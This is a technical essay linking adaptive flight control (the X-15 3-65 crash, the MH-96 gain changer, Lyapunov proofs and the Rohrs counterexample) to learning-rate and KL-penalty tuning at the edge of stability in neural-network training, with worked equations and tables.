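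From 10:31:40 Adams rocked the wings for one of the experiments. He exceeded the planned bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had disengaged, and he re-engaged them within about five seconds. The aircraft peaked at around 266,000 feet, and shortly afterwards, at 10:33:05, he switched to a left-hand stick that worked the rockets directly. His main attitude instrument had two display modes, and he seems to have read it as though it were in the other mode. His inputs turned the nose further off course. The automatic rockets would have resisted the turn if they had been on. By 240,000 feet the aircraft was at right angles to its flight path. It went into a spin, which Adams reported at 10:34:01.

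During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that should have lowered the gains, and all the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, at about 120,000 feet, in a steep inverted dive. As it fell into denser air, the tail surfaces became more effective, so the pitch gain should have come down. It stayed high, and at 10:34:37 the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only flight accident to have killed a crew member on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

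The last oscillation persisted because the surfaces could move no faster than 26° per second, which made them lag behind the controller's commands. They moved through 20° from end to end at that speed, so one full cycle took about 1.5 seconds. If the controller commanded a smooth swing of 20° to either side with that period, the command would reach 82° per second. The surface would instead trace a triangular wave of only 10° to either side, 60° of phase, or about a quarter of a second, behind the command. This extra lag keeps the oscillation going, but the oscillation doesn't grow forever because the surface delivers a smaller fraction of a larger command.

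### What the adaptive system contributed

The adaptive system was involved in the loss of control, but much more directly in the break-up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the MH-96 induced the limit cycle and that the resulting loads destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the system when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. The spin came from a longer chain of failures, one of which involved the gain's second use as a switch for the rockets.

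The other causes of the accident had little to do with adaptation. Management had not required environmental tests for experiments that counted as non-critical. Flight controllers on the ground could see erratic telemetry and knew about two malfunction lights, yet 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin they told him he was in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight was very likely recoverable if the controllers had aborted it when they saw those signs. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts that the original investigation also blamed vertigo, because nothing else seemed to explain why Adams had not noticed his heading. The later analysis found no evidence that disorientation had impaired him during the climb or the experiments. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts more weight on how electrical and instrument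 failures shaped his decisions.

Thompson and Welsh list several design changes that would have prevented the final oscillation without changing the adaptive principle, such as faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. But they write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work regardless of such design compromises. Their judgment seems fair. A fixed-gain X-15 might also have spun if its pilot had misread the same instrument, but it would have had no gain changer to drive its gains to maximum during the descent.

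### A rescue in simulation

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked what would have happened with a modern adaptive controller whose design comes with a stability proof. They modeled the aircraft's movement and rotation in all three dimensions and added a reconstruction of the MH-96. To represent the electrical disturbance, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand pitch and roll surface by 80% at 80 seconds into the run.

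With the old controller, the simulated aircraft's heading drifted to about 15°, paused there near the top of the climb, then drifted further. The aircraft left its planned path and spun, and the adaptive gains went into a limit cycle. With the modern controller, it finished the mission close to the planned path, even though damage had reduced the control surface's effective deflection from 30° to 6° on either side. Dydek and colleagues concluded that all 200 flights of the X-15 programme would have been safe with such a controller.

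The simulation does not support so strong a claim. It covered one typical high-altitude mission, with and without one fault, and that fault differed from the real one. In the accident, noise lowered the gains and switched off the rockets, and the noise stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. In the simulation, a tail surface permanently lost most of its power. The model had no reaction rockets, since its control inputs were the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder. A simple feedback controller replaced the pilot, so the simulation could not include a pilot misreading an instrument. The simulation also did not reproduce the reported excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

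The actuators matter most for the break-up. The model limited how far the surfaces could move, but its description gives no limit on how fast, and the real surfaces were oscillating at their speed limit when the aircraft came apart. A modern controller might have coped with that speed limit too, but this comparison didn't test it. Dydek and colleagues wrote that flight data from the crash were unavailable, but Thompson and Welsh had published a record of the gains, attitudes and surface movements in 1970. In the 2010 version, Dydek and colleagues are more careful, writing only that the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led to" the instability.

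The simulation does show that the newer design tolerates a large, lasting loss of control power and the old one does not. To study the limit cycle, NASA's engineers went back to describing-function analysis, a pencil-and-paper technique that approximates how a saturating part responds to an oscillation, much as in the calculation above. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

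### How training reaches its own limit

Gradient descent has a critical gain too. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance $x$ from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the shower condition applies and $\eta\lambda$ must lie between 0 and 2. A network has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest, called the *sharpness*, sets the limit. If the loss were exactly quadratic, training would diverge as soon as the sharpness exceeded $2/\eta$.

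Real networks behave differently, as Jeremy Cohen and colleagues documented in 2021. They used *full-batch* training, in which every step uses all the training data. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises their finding that the sharpness rises steadily until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates in the short run but keeps falling in the long run. Cohen's group called this the *edge of stability*, and the rise before it *progressive sharpening*. In an example from *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), a small image classifier trains at $\eta=0.5$, which puts the edge at a sharpness of 4. Halving the learning rate would move the edge to 8.

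So the plant moves until it meets the controller's limit. A model with just two variables, which Alex Damian and colleagues proposed in 2022, explains why it doesn't go far beyond. The first variable, $x$, is the position of the weights along the steepest direction, and each step multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$ as before. The second is the sharpness:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(a - b\,x_t^2).$$

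The constant $a$ is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness. The term with $b$ arises because the curvature varies from place to place. Along the steepest direction the loss contains $\lambda x^2/2$, so when $x$ is large, moving the weights to where $\lambda$ is smaller can lower the loss. Gradient descent does this automatically, which lowers the sharpness by an amount proportional to $x^2$.

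Take $\eta=0.1$, which puts the edge at 20, and let $a=b=2$. From a sharpness of 19 and $x=0.5$, the model goes through this cycle:

| Step | Sharpness $\lambda$ | Size of $x$ | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 0.50 | Below the edge, $x$ shrinks and the sharpness rises |
| 7 | 20.2 | 0.34 | The sharpness has just crossed the edge, and $x$ starts to grow |
| 19 | 21.8 | 1.14 | $x$ is now large enough to push the sharpness down |
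| 25 | 19.4 | 2.25 | Back below the edge, $x$ starts to shrink again |
| 30 | 17.2 | 0.76 | The push has faded, and the sharpness is about to rise again |

The value of $x$ also changes sign at every step, which makes the loss jitter. This oscillation brings the sharpness back down, even though nothing in the loop measures the sharpness or adjusts the learning rate.

In this example, the swings widen from one cycle to the next, though more slowly if $a$ is smaller. The model leaves out higher-order terms that tend to steady the process in real networks.

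### Tuners that insist on a falling loss

Classical methods for choosing a learning rate work against this mechanism. A *line search* tries a step, checks whether the loss has fallen enough, and shortens the step if it hasn't. A *greedy* rule approximates the loss along the step by a parabola and moves to its lowest point. Both are sensible ways to get the most out of the next step. *Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, tested them on several neural networks with full batches, the setting such methods were designed for. Both did worse than a well-chosen constant learning rate. The line search was sometimes ahead early in training, but it stalled later.

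Measurements showed that the tuners cut the learning rate about a thousandfold over the run while the sharpness kept growing, and the product of the two stayed just below 2. The gradients grew less than tenfold, too little to offset the lower learning rate, so the steps got shorter and progress slowed.

In the two-variable model, we can imitate such a tuner by setting $\eta_t = 1.9/\lambda_t$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by −0.9, so $x$ and the term that lowers the sharpness soon vanish. The sharpness then rises by $1.9a/\lambda$ at every step. The tuner responds by lowering the learning rate, which moves the edge up and allows the sharpness to keep rising. In the example above, the sharpness would reach about 276 after 10,000 steps, and the learning rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.007. Roulet and colleagues call this a snowball effect.

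The null step in hypergradient descent, which skips any update that would raise the loss, may have the same problem. In full-batch training of a network at the edge of stability, the oscillation that briefly raises the loss also helps limit the sharpness, and a null step could block it.

Roulet and colleagues tried the opposite approach with a rule they call CDAT, which aims for the edge. For a plain gradient step, let $g$ be the gradient and $H$ the matrix of curvatures. The parabola along the step is

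$$f - \eta\,\|g\|^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\,g^\top H g.$$

The parabola's lowest point is at $\eta = \|g\|^2/(g^\top Hg)$, which is the greedy choice. At twice that value the parabola is back at the current loss, so under the approximation the step does not reduce the loss. CDAT multiplies the greedy rate by $\sigma$, with $\sigma=1$ for the greedy rule and $\sigma=2$ for the edge of stability. When the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, $\sigma=2$ gives exactly $2/\lambda$.

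With full batches, $\sigma=2$ always beat the greedy rule and generally matched or beat a tuned constant rate. Setting $\sigma$ slightly past the edge, at 2.0625, worked better still in all but one case. At $\sigma=2.5$, training generally diverged eventually. Near the edge, the sharpness stopped rising and fell a little. The learning rate rose early in the run, much as it does in the warm-up phase that developers usually schedule by hand.

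On an ordinary convex quadratic, $\sigma=1$ is the best choice and anything above 2 can diverge, so classical optimisation theory would have led to the rule that performed worse. The two-variable model does better but is still too strict. Extended to CDAT, it predicts runaway sharpening for any $\sigma$ below 2 and divergence for any $\sigma$ above 2, but the real networks could be trained with a range of values around 2.

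CDAT's advantage shrank with *mini-batches*, the small batches on which developers train large models. The curvature measured on a single batch can be higher or lower than that of the whole loss, and the best $\sigma$ fell as the batches got smaller. At some batch sizes the greedy rule performed best. Sharpening is also weaker with mini-batches, so an edge-seeking tuner has less to control. This may explain why earlier researchers had good results with line searches on mini-batches. For large models, then, the experiments are better evidence of how a tuner can go wrong than of CDAT's practical value.

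*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that progressive sharpening happens only if the sharpness would settle above its starting level and the effective learning rate allows the rise. A tuner designed to counter sharpening may therefore have nothing to do on some models. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the stability threshold from a quantity defined on a single training step. It also shows that in two-layer linear networks, oscillation grows continuously from zero as the learning rate passes this threshold, so slightly exceeding the threshold causes only a small oscillation.

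Other papers study conditions closer to everyday practice. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* examines the gap between the sharpness and the full-batch threshold in mini-batch training. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses Adam, which adds adaptive feedback by rescaling each step, and proves that oscillation occurs with Adam too.

### Two edges compared

The MH-96 and CDAT are both designed to hold the product of a gain and the plant's sensitivity at the limit of stability. This product is $cK$ in the aircraft and $\eta\lambda$ in training. When it gets too large in a network, the growing oscillation lowers $\lambda$. The aircraft had no such correction because $c$ depended on airspeed and air density. Only the gain changer could bring the product down, and it relied on a signal that saturation could hide. The actuators' speed limit did bound the oscillation, but at a size that the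 structure couldn't survive.

The runs at $\sigma=2.5$ showed that the restoring force in a network also has limits. The force depends on the curvature changing with the weights. Hypergradient descent produced its repeated spikes on a quadratic loss, which has the same curvature everywhere, so $b$ is zero and there is no force to reduce the sharpness. In a network, the restoring force takes many steps to reduce the sharpness, so a tuner that raises the learning rate quickly could outpace it.

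Both tuners also depend on clean measurements. Electrical noise lowered the MH-96's gain unnecessarily, and the noise of small batches shifts CDAT's estimate of the edge. The rockets show the risk of using a tuned setting as a signal for something else. A low gain normally meant dense air, but noise also lowered the gain in thin air. A training system that uses a line search would make the same mistake if it treated a falling learning rate as a sign that the run was nearly finished, since the line search can cut the rate a thousandfold in response to growing sharpness alone.

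The comparison with adaptive control fails most clearly over safety margins. After the X-15 accident, an engineer would want to keep the gain well below the critical level. In full-batch training, a tuner that always keeps the learning rate slightly below the current edge of stability starts a feedback loop in which the loss becomes sharper, the edge drops, and the tuner lowers the learning rate again. A constant learning rate avoids this because the sharpness at which training becomes unstable stays fixed. The tuners that stayed below the edge were slow but did not diverge, and a developer who fears a ruined run more than wasted computing time might accept that.

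For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA chose a fixed-gain controller with an added adaptive part. The adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its planned attitude and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear in the control loop. This is the same basic idea as the MH-96, but the fixed controller provides most of the control, and the engineers tied the adaptive part to classical stability margins. NASA tested the system in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion over more than 100 trajectories.

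## What the stability proofs show and what they assume

Whitaker's group derived its tuning rule from the sensible aim of reducing error, but the derivation did not guarantee stability. In the mid-1960s, Butchart, Shackcloth and Parks instead chose a Lyapunov function first and then looked for a tuning rule that would never let it increase. By 1980, theorists had stability proofs of this kind for a wide class of plants. Two years later, a group at MIT made several of the proven controllers go unstable in simulation. The proofs were correct, but the simulated plants violated the proofs' assumptions, and an AI training run violates them too.

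### A complete proof

Let $x$ be the distance of some quantity from where the designer wants it, and suppose that

$$\dot x = ax + u,$$

where $u$ is the control signal and $a$ is an unknown constant. If $a$ is positive, the deviation grows by itself, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a palm. With the controller $u=-kx$ the plant becomes $\dot x=(a-k)x$, so any constant gain $k$ above $a$ makes the deviation die out. The designer doesn't know $a$, so the tuner simply raises the gain for as long as there is a deviation:

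$$\dot k = \gamma x^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the adaptation rate. For the proof, pick the number $k^*=a+1$, a gain that would certainly work, and define

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The rate of change of $V$ is

$$\dot V = x\dot x + \frac{(k-k^*)\,\dot k}{\gamma} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-a-1)x^2 = -x^2.$$

The unknown $a$ has cancelled. Nobody could calculate $V$ during a run, because it contains $a$, but the tuning rule uses only $x$.

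Neither term of $V$ can be negative, and $V$ falls at the rate $x^2$. $V$ therefore never increases, so both $x$ and $k$ stay bounded. The total of $x^2$ over all time is also at most the starting value of $V$, and since $x$ cannot change abruptly, $x$ must converge to zero. This holds for every value of $a$, every positive adaptation rate and every starting point.

The gain $k$ stops rising once the deviation has gone, generally at a value other than $k^*$. The proof does not show that $k$ reaches $k^*$, and it works with any number above $a$ as $k^*$.

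### Bounded is not safe

The same calculation gives the exact size of the worst deviation. If we put $k^*=a$ instead, $\dot V$ is zero and $V$ stays constant. Starting from $x=1$ and $k=0$, the deviation grows until $k$ reaches $a$, and at that moment

$$x_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{1 + a^2/\gamma}.$$

For $a=10$, with time in seconds, three adaptation rates give these runs:

| Adaptation rate $\gamma$ | Peak of $x$ | Time of peak | Final gain |
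|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.53 s | 20.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.30 s | 20.0 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.06 s | 24.1 |

The theorem covers all three equally, but a system that breaks when $x$ passes 5 would survive only the last. Brian Anderson has remarked that theorems of this kind would allow a million amperes in a ten-watt motor.

A designer who knows that $a$ is at most 10 can use the formula to calculate that keeping the peak below 2 takes a $\gamma$ above about 33. Faster tuning is safer in this example, whereas the MIT rule went unstable when it ran too fast. But this depends on the plant matching the designer's model exactly. If there are two lags of a hundredth of a second each between the controller and the plant, the loop is stable only for gains below 162. In a run that starts at $x=100$ with $\gamma=100$, the gain rises at a million per second and passes 162 in less than a fifth of a millisecond,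 before the delayed control signal has had any effect. The gain can't fall afterward, because $x^2$ is never negative. Without the lags, the same run ends harmlessly with a gain of 1,010.

One can also build the limit into the Lyapunov function. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe *barrier* functions, which replace $x^2$ with an expression like $\log\frac{L^2}{L^2-x^2}$ that goes to infinity as $x$ approaches a limit $L$. In the example above, the tuning rule becomes $\dot k = \gamma x^2/(L^2-x^2)$, so the tuner speeds up without bound near the limit, and $x$ provably never reaches it. With $L=2$ and $\gamma=10$, the deviation peaks at 1.99997, compared with 3.3 under the ordinary rule. The proof of safety therefore leaves a margin of only 0.00003, which a tiny lag or measurement error would use up.

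### The conditions of 1980

A real plant has many unknown numbers, where the example has only one, and its controller usually measures only the output rather than the state. In 1978 Feuer and Morse, and separately Narendra and Valavani, published controllers with stability proofs for the simpler plants of this kind. In 1980 Morse, and Narendra with Lin and Valavani, proved stability for the general case in continuous time, and Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines did the same for controllers that act at regular sampling instants. Egardt showed that many competing designs were special cases of a few schemes. All of these proofs are for linear plants with constant coefficients and rely on four facts about the plant.

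The designer has to know the sign of the plant's gain. If the control signal in the example acted in the opposite direction, every increase in $k$ would drive $x$ further away, and with $a=10$ and $\gamma=1$, $x$ and $k$ would both reach infinity within 0.3 seconds. Nussbaum showed in 1983 how to manage without knowing the sign. Annaswamy and Fradkov caution that some methods that relax the 1980 conditions rely on very high gains and are not robust.

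The designer also needs an upper bound on the plant's *order*, the number of variables that make up its state. The bound determines how many adjustable settings the controller needs, about two for each state variable. With too few settings, there may be no combination of values that makes the plant behave like the reference model, and the proof requires such a combination to serve as $k^*$.

The *relative degree* is the number of times one has to differentiate the output before the input appears, so it measures how directly the input acts on the output. For $\dot y=-y+2u$ it is one, and each further lag between input and output adds one. When the relative degree is one, the designer can choose a *strictly positive real* reference model, meaning one whose output lags its input by at most 90° at every frequency, and a simple rule like the one above then has a stability proof. A higher relative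 degree needs a more complicated rule, and the designer still has to know the relative degree. For sampled controllers, the corresponding condition is that the delay is a known whole number of sampling periods.

The last condition is that the plant has *stable zeros*, which rules out plants where holding the output steady requires an ever larger input. For example, holding the output of the plant $y_{t+1}=u_t-2u_{t-1}$ at 1 requires inputs of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. After ten steps the output is still 1, but the input is 1,023.

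### The Rohrs counterexample

Every physical plant has small, fast lags that its model leaves out, so nobody can know its true order or relative degree. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues tested what happens when these unmodelled dynamics are present in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). Valavani had co-written two of the papers containing the original proofs.

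Their plant was

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u.$$

The designer knew only the factor $2/(s+1)$. The other factor responds about fifteen times as fast and is well damped, so most engineers would ignore it. The reference model was $3/(s+3)$, and the controller was $u=k_r r+k_y y$, where $r$ is the command. If the known factor were the whole plant, $k_r=1.5$ and $k_y=-1$ would match the model exactly. The runs started from $k_r=1.14$ and $k_y=-0.65$, with both adaptation rates equal to one.

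With constant settings, this plant is easy to control. The loop remains stable until $k_y$ reaches about −17, so an engineer could increase the starting feedback gain 26-fold before anything went wrong. With the tuner running, most of the simulations failed:

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Output swings and gains grow steadily, then the loop goes unstable |
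| $0.3+2.0\sin 8t$ | None | No instability |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | The output seems to settle, but $k_y$ drifts until the loop goes unstable |
| 0 | 3, constant | A long quiet period with a steady error while $k_y$ drifts, then instability |

Rohrs and colleagues trace the failures to three operations that all these tuners perform. The tuner multiplies the error by a signal from the loop, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the same signal. If the error and the signal contain the same frequency, their product usually has a non-zero average. The integral then grows for as long as the oscillation lasts, so a bounded error can produce an unbounded gain.

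At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags its input by 180°, with 86° from the known factor and 94° from the neglected one. The output therefore moves in the opposite direction to the command. When the command is high, the output falls short, so the tuner raises $k_r$, which makes the output fall further short.

In the last run, the command is zero, so the error is the measured output $z$ and the rule becomes $\dot k_y=-z^2$. As in the broom example, the gain can move in only one direction, but here the constant disturbance keeps $z$ from reaching zero. The instability begins about 13 minutes into the run, according to a rough calculation that assumes the plant keeps up with the slow change in the gain. With a disturbance of 0.3 instead of 3, it would take about 22 hours. Rohrs and colleagues stress that a smaller disturbance only postpones the failure.

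They also tested a plant with a less well-damped neglected factor, $100/(s^2+8s+100)$, for which $k_y$ must stay above about −4.4. A disturbance of $0.1\sin 8t$, a fifth as large as before, destabilised it in about the same time, because the gain drifted more slowly but started closer to its limit. Low-pass filtering the plant's output did not help, and filtering the error only lowered the dangerous frequency.

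They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, because instability would follow "with high probability". An earlier version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), had reported failures from disturbances of a few millionths. Other researchers found errors in those simulations, and the corrected runs used disturbances between 0.1 and 3. The corrected runs still showed the same mechanism, but they did not support the impression that adaptive controllers fail under the slightest disturbance.

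### What the counterexample left standing

The proofs require a phase lag below 90° at every frequency. In *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper*, Åström (1985) replied that this condition, which had been broken, was sufficient for stability but not necessary. Anderson made the same point in a later review of the field's failures. If the tuner is slow, averaging shows that stability depends on the lag at the frequencies present in the signals.

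In the runs of Rohrs and colleagues, the lag at the starting gains exceeds 90° at every frequency above about 4 radians per second, so the proof does not apply to this plant, whatever the command. The run at 8 radians per second showed no instability, even though the lag at that frequency is 133°.

A short calculation shows why. For a command that is a pure sine wave of frequency $\omega$, the plant's output equals the model's exactly when

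$$k_y = -\frac{548+28\omega^2}{458}, \qquad k_r = \frac{3\,(259-\omega^2)}{458}.$$

| Command frequency (radians per second) | Matching $k_y$ | Matching $k_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | −2.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | −5.1 | 1.3 |
| 12 | −10.0 | 0.75 |
| 16.1 | −17.0 | 0 |

For slow commands, the matching settings are close to the −1 and 1.5 of the simplified plant. As the frequency rises, the tuner has to distort its first-order model more to fit the third-order plant. At a frequency of 16.1, the matching $k_y$ is the value at which the loop becomes unstable, and above that frequency no stable pair of settings matches. Rohrs and colleagues had the tuner adapt to a command at a frequency where the designer's model was badly wrong.

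The failures with a constant command have a different cause, poor *excitation*. A constant command gives the tuner data only on how the plant behaves at rest. Any pair with $k_r=\tfrac12-k_y$ gives the correct resting output, including $k_y=-1$ with $k_r=1.5$ and $k_y=-17$ with $k_r=17.5$. The data can't distinguish between these pairs, so even a weak disturbance can push the settings along this line to its unstable end.

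Åström and Anderson were right about the mathematics, and a designer can follow their advice by keeping fast commands away from the tuner. Rohrs and colleagues had already conceded that restricting the command would fix that part of the problem, but their main complaint was about disturbances, which a designer does not choose. Theorists changed the tuning rules to deal with disturbances. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues limited how far the settings can move and proved robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose whole state the controller can measure. The counterexample became a standard test. Gregory, Valavani and colleagues flew a small uncrewed aircraft with artificially added dynamics based on it, and their L1 adaptive controller stayed stable.

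### The same conditions in a training run

The obvious Lyapunov function for a training run is the loss. With an infinitely small learning rate, gradient descent could never raise the loss, but with real step sizes it often does. Roulet and colleagues tested line searches that require the loss to fall, and these trained networks worse than a constant learning rate did. A Lyapunov function for a tuned training run would have to allow temporary rises in the loss, and nobody has a general one for large networks.

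The 1980 conditions are easier to translate. Knowing the sign of the gain means knowing which way a measurement moves when the tuner raises a setting. For the KL penalty, this follows from a short argument. Let one model be the best possible at penalty $\beta_1$ and another the best at a larger penalty $\beta_2$, with average rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ and divergences $K_1$ and $K_2$. Since each is the best at its own penalty,

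$$R_1-\beta_1K_1 \ge R_2-\beta_1K_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_2-\beta_2K_2 \ge R_1-\beta_2K_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(K_1-K_2)\ge 0$, so a larger penalty never leads to a larger divergence at the optimum. The model is not at the optimum during training, so the result may not hold then, but a developer can check the sign of the penalty's effect on divergence by running two copies from the same saved model with slightly different penalties.

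The sign of the learning rate's effect on the loss can change. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies the loss by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, so the loss falls by 19% per step both at $\eta\lambda=0.1$ and at $\eta\lambda=1.9$. To speed up training, a tuner should raise the rate in the first case and lower it in the second, but it cannot distinguish the two cases using the loss curve alone. Hypergradient descent avoids this problem by comparing successive gradients.

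A developer knows the order of a training run better than any aircraft engineer knows that of an aircraft, because the code fixes the number of weights and optimiser variables and the developer can read every one of them. But there may be billions of these variables, and the controllers of 1980 would need about twice as many adjustable settings. A typical tuner has one, so the developer can at best ask whether some value of it meets one target. Some value of the KL penalty usually does, but a single penalty cannot also control how the model's behaviour changes within the permitted distance.

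The relative degree corresponds to the delay before a change of setting shows up in the measurement. Ziegler's KL controller shows how much depends on it. If rewards follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ under the reference model, the best model at penalty $\beta$ has a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so a 1% higher penalty means a divergence about 2% lower. If the model got there at once, the controller would remove a fifth of any small error at each update. Real training takes longer. Suppose the model approaches its new optimum with a time constant of $N_1$ updates, and the developer smooths the measured divergence over another $N_2$ updates to reduce noise. If the updates are treated as a continuous process, the divergence in this simplified loop swings more and more widely unless

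$$\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_2} > 0.2.$$

With $N_1=500$ and $N_2=10$ the sum is 0.102, so the swings grow until the clip on the error limits them, much as the maximum speed of the tail surfaces limited the swings on the X-15. Reducing the controller's factor from 0.1 to 0.03 would damp them. A developer can measure both lags by changing $\beta$ in a copy of the run and counting updates, although the lags may change later in training.

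Stable zeros are the hardest condition to check, because the danger lies in a quantity the tuner doesn't measure. A developer who watched only the falling loss under a line search, for example, would miss the runaway sharpness for some time. Logging the setting itself helps, since a penalty or learning rate that keeps moving while the error stays near zero is a warning sign, but it doesn't help if the growing quantity is one that nobody thought to log.

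Beyond these four conditions, the proofs assume constant coefficients and no disturbances, and neither assumption holds in training. The sharpness changes during the run, and in reinforcement learning the data change too, because the model generates them. Random batches add noise at every step.

### A proof for neural-network models

In 2021 Annaswamy and Fradkov listed an open problem that arises when the controller is a neural network and the plant changes in a way the network's training did not cover. They pointed out that very few stability results allow all layers of a network to change during operation, because the loss is not convex in the weights of the inner layers.

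*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) addresses a related problem, where the network is the tuner's model of the plant. The design follows the self-tuning regulator of 1973. At each step, the regulator fits the model to the entire history by least squares, treats the fit as exact, and picks the input that should bring the next output to its target. Li proves that the average of the squared inputs and outputs stays bounded, and that the average squared tracking error falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest level any controller can reach. These results don't require the fitted weights to converge or the input to vary enough to identify them.

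The first condition is that the true parameters lie in a known *compact* set, which here means that they have known limits. Li shows with an example why limits matter. The plant is

$$y_{t+1}=u_t-2y_t\,b(y_t-\theta),$$

where $b$ is a narrow bump of height 1 that vanishes more than a quarter of a unit from its centre. The true $\theta$ is 0, the target is 0, there is no noise, and the output starts at 1. Suppose the regulator guesses that the bump is at 1. It expects the bump to pull the output down by 2 and applies an input of 2 to compensate. There is no bump at 1, so the output becomes 2. The regulator now guesses that the bump is at 2, which fits all the data perfectly, since the output has never been near 2 before. The next output is 4, then 8, and it doubles forever, although every fit has zero error.

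If the regulator's estimate of $\theta$ is limited to values between −10 and 10, the output peaks at 16 and then drops to zero, because no permitted estimate puts a bump there. If estimates up to 1,000 are allowed, the peak is 1,024. Both systems satisfy the theorem. A designer who chooses wide limits to be sure of including the true value must therefore accept a larger peak. A developer can easily limit a network's weights, but cannot easily check that a good model of the plant lies within those limits.

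Limits on the unknowns have also led to stronger guarantees for linear plants. In *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited*, Miller (2017) assumed that the plant's parameters lie in a compact, convex set. He proved that deviations die out exponentially and that the effect of noise is at most a fixed multiple of the noise. By comparison, Li's guarantee covers long-run averages, and its bound on the peaks lets them grow slowly over time.

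Li also requires that the predictions of any two permitted models differ by no more than a multiple of the size of the signals, that every model the regulator selects has an input that would meet the target, and that the plant satisfies a version of the stable-zeros condition. Networks with the usual activation functions and limited weights meet the first condition. If the differences can grow faster than the signals, there are classes of plants with enough unknown parameters that no controller can stabilise all of them. *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (Zhang, Wahlberg and Zhang, 2026) cites an example with a single unknown coefficient. Least-squares adaptive control can stabilise the plant if the term multiplied by that coefficient grows more slowly than the fourth power of the state, but not if it grows like the fourth power or a higher one. The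 paper's own theorem covers plants shaped like a simple recurrent network. It again assumes that the unknowns lie in a compact set, and its guarantee is again about averages.

Li's result still holds when there are unmodelled dynamics if the model's error is small enough. The error may grow in proportion to the signals, but only up to a threshold $\delta_0$ that depends on the model, the plant and the noise. Li notes that a larger network may fit the plant better and yet have a lower threshold, so adding layers could mean the guarantee no longer applies to a system. How the threshold depends on the network's size is still an open question.

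The number of parameters, $d$, also determines how quickly the guarantee takes effect. With well-behaved noise, the bound on the average prediction error shrinks roughly like $T^{-2/(d+2)}$ after $T$ steps, and Li constructs examples in which this regulator does no better. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps with 10 parameters and about two million billion times as many with 100. With 100 parameters, even a model with a tenth of the unmodelled error lowers that error's contribution to the bound by only about 9%. The theorem shows that self-tuning with a neural-network model can be stable in principle, but for networks of practical size its rates are almost no guide to the length of any real run.

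## Slow drift and the limits that contain it

In one of the failed runs by Rohrs and colleagues, a gain drifted towards its stability limit for many minutes while nothing seemed wrong. Engineers in the 1980s also saw a related failure they called *bursting*, in which an adaptive system would break into violent oscillation after a long quiet period, recover without help, and later do it again. Control theorists found several ways to contain the drift that causes bursting, all with drawbacks. Language-model training can also improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse, and some developers now use safeguards that resemble the classical ones.

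### How a quiet system bursts

Brian Anderson gave the standard explanation in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). A first-order plant with two unknown numbers, $b$ and $c$, is enough to show it:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - c\,y_t + b\,u_t.$$

Under a constant input $u$, the output settles at $(b/c)\,u$. A long record of steady running therefore determines only the ratio $b/c$. If the true values are $b=1$ and $c=0.5$, the record is fitted equally well by $b=2$ and $c=1$, or by $b=0.4$ and $c=0.2$.

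Suppose the controller estimates both numbers and picks the input that should bring the next output to a target $r$, which means $u = (r-(1-\hat c)\,y)/\hat b$. If both estimates are wrong by the same factor $s$, their ratio is still right, and a little algebra gives

$$y_{t+1} - r = \left(1-\frac1s\right)(y_t - r).$$

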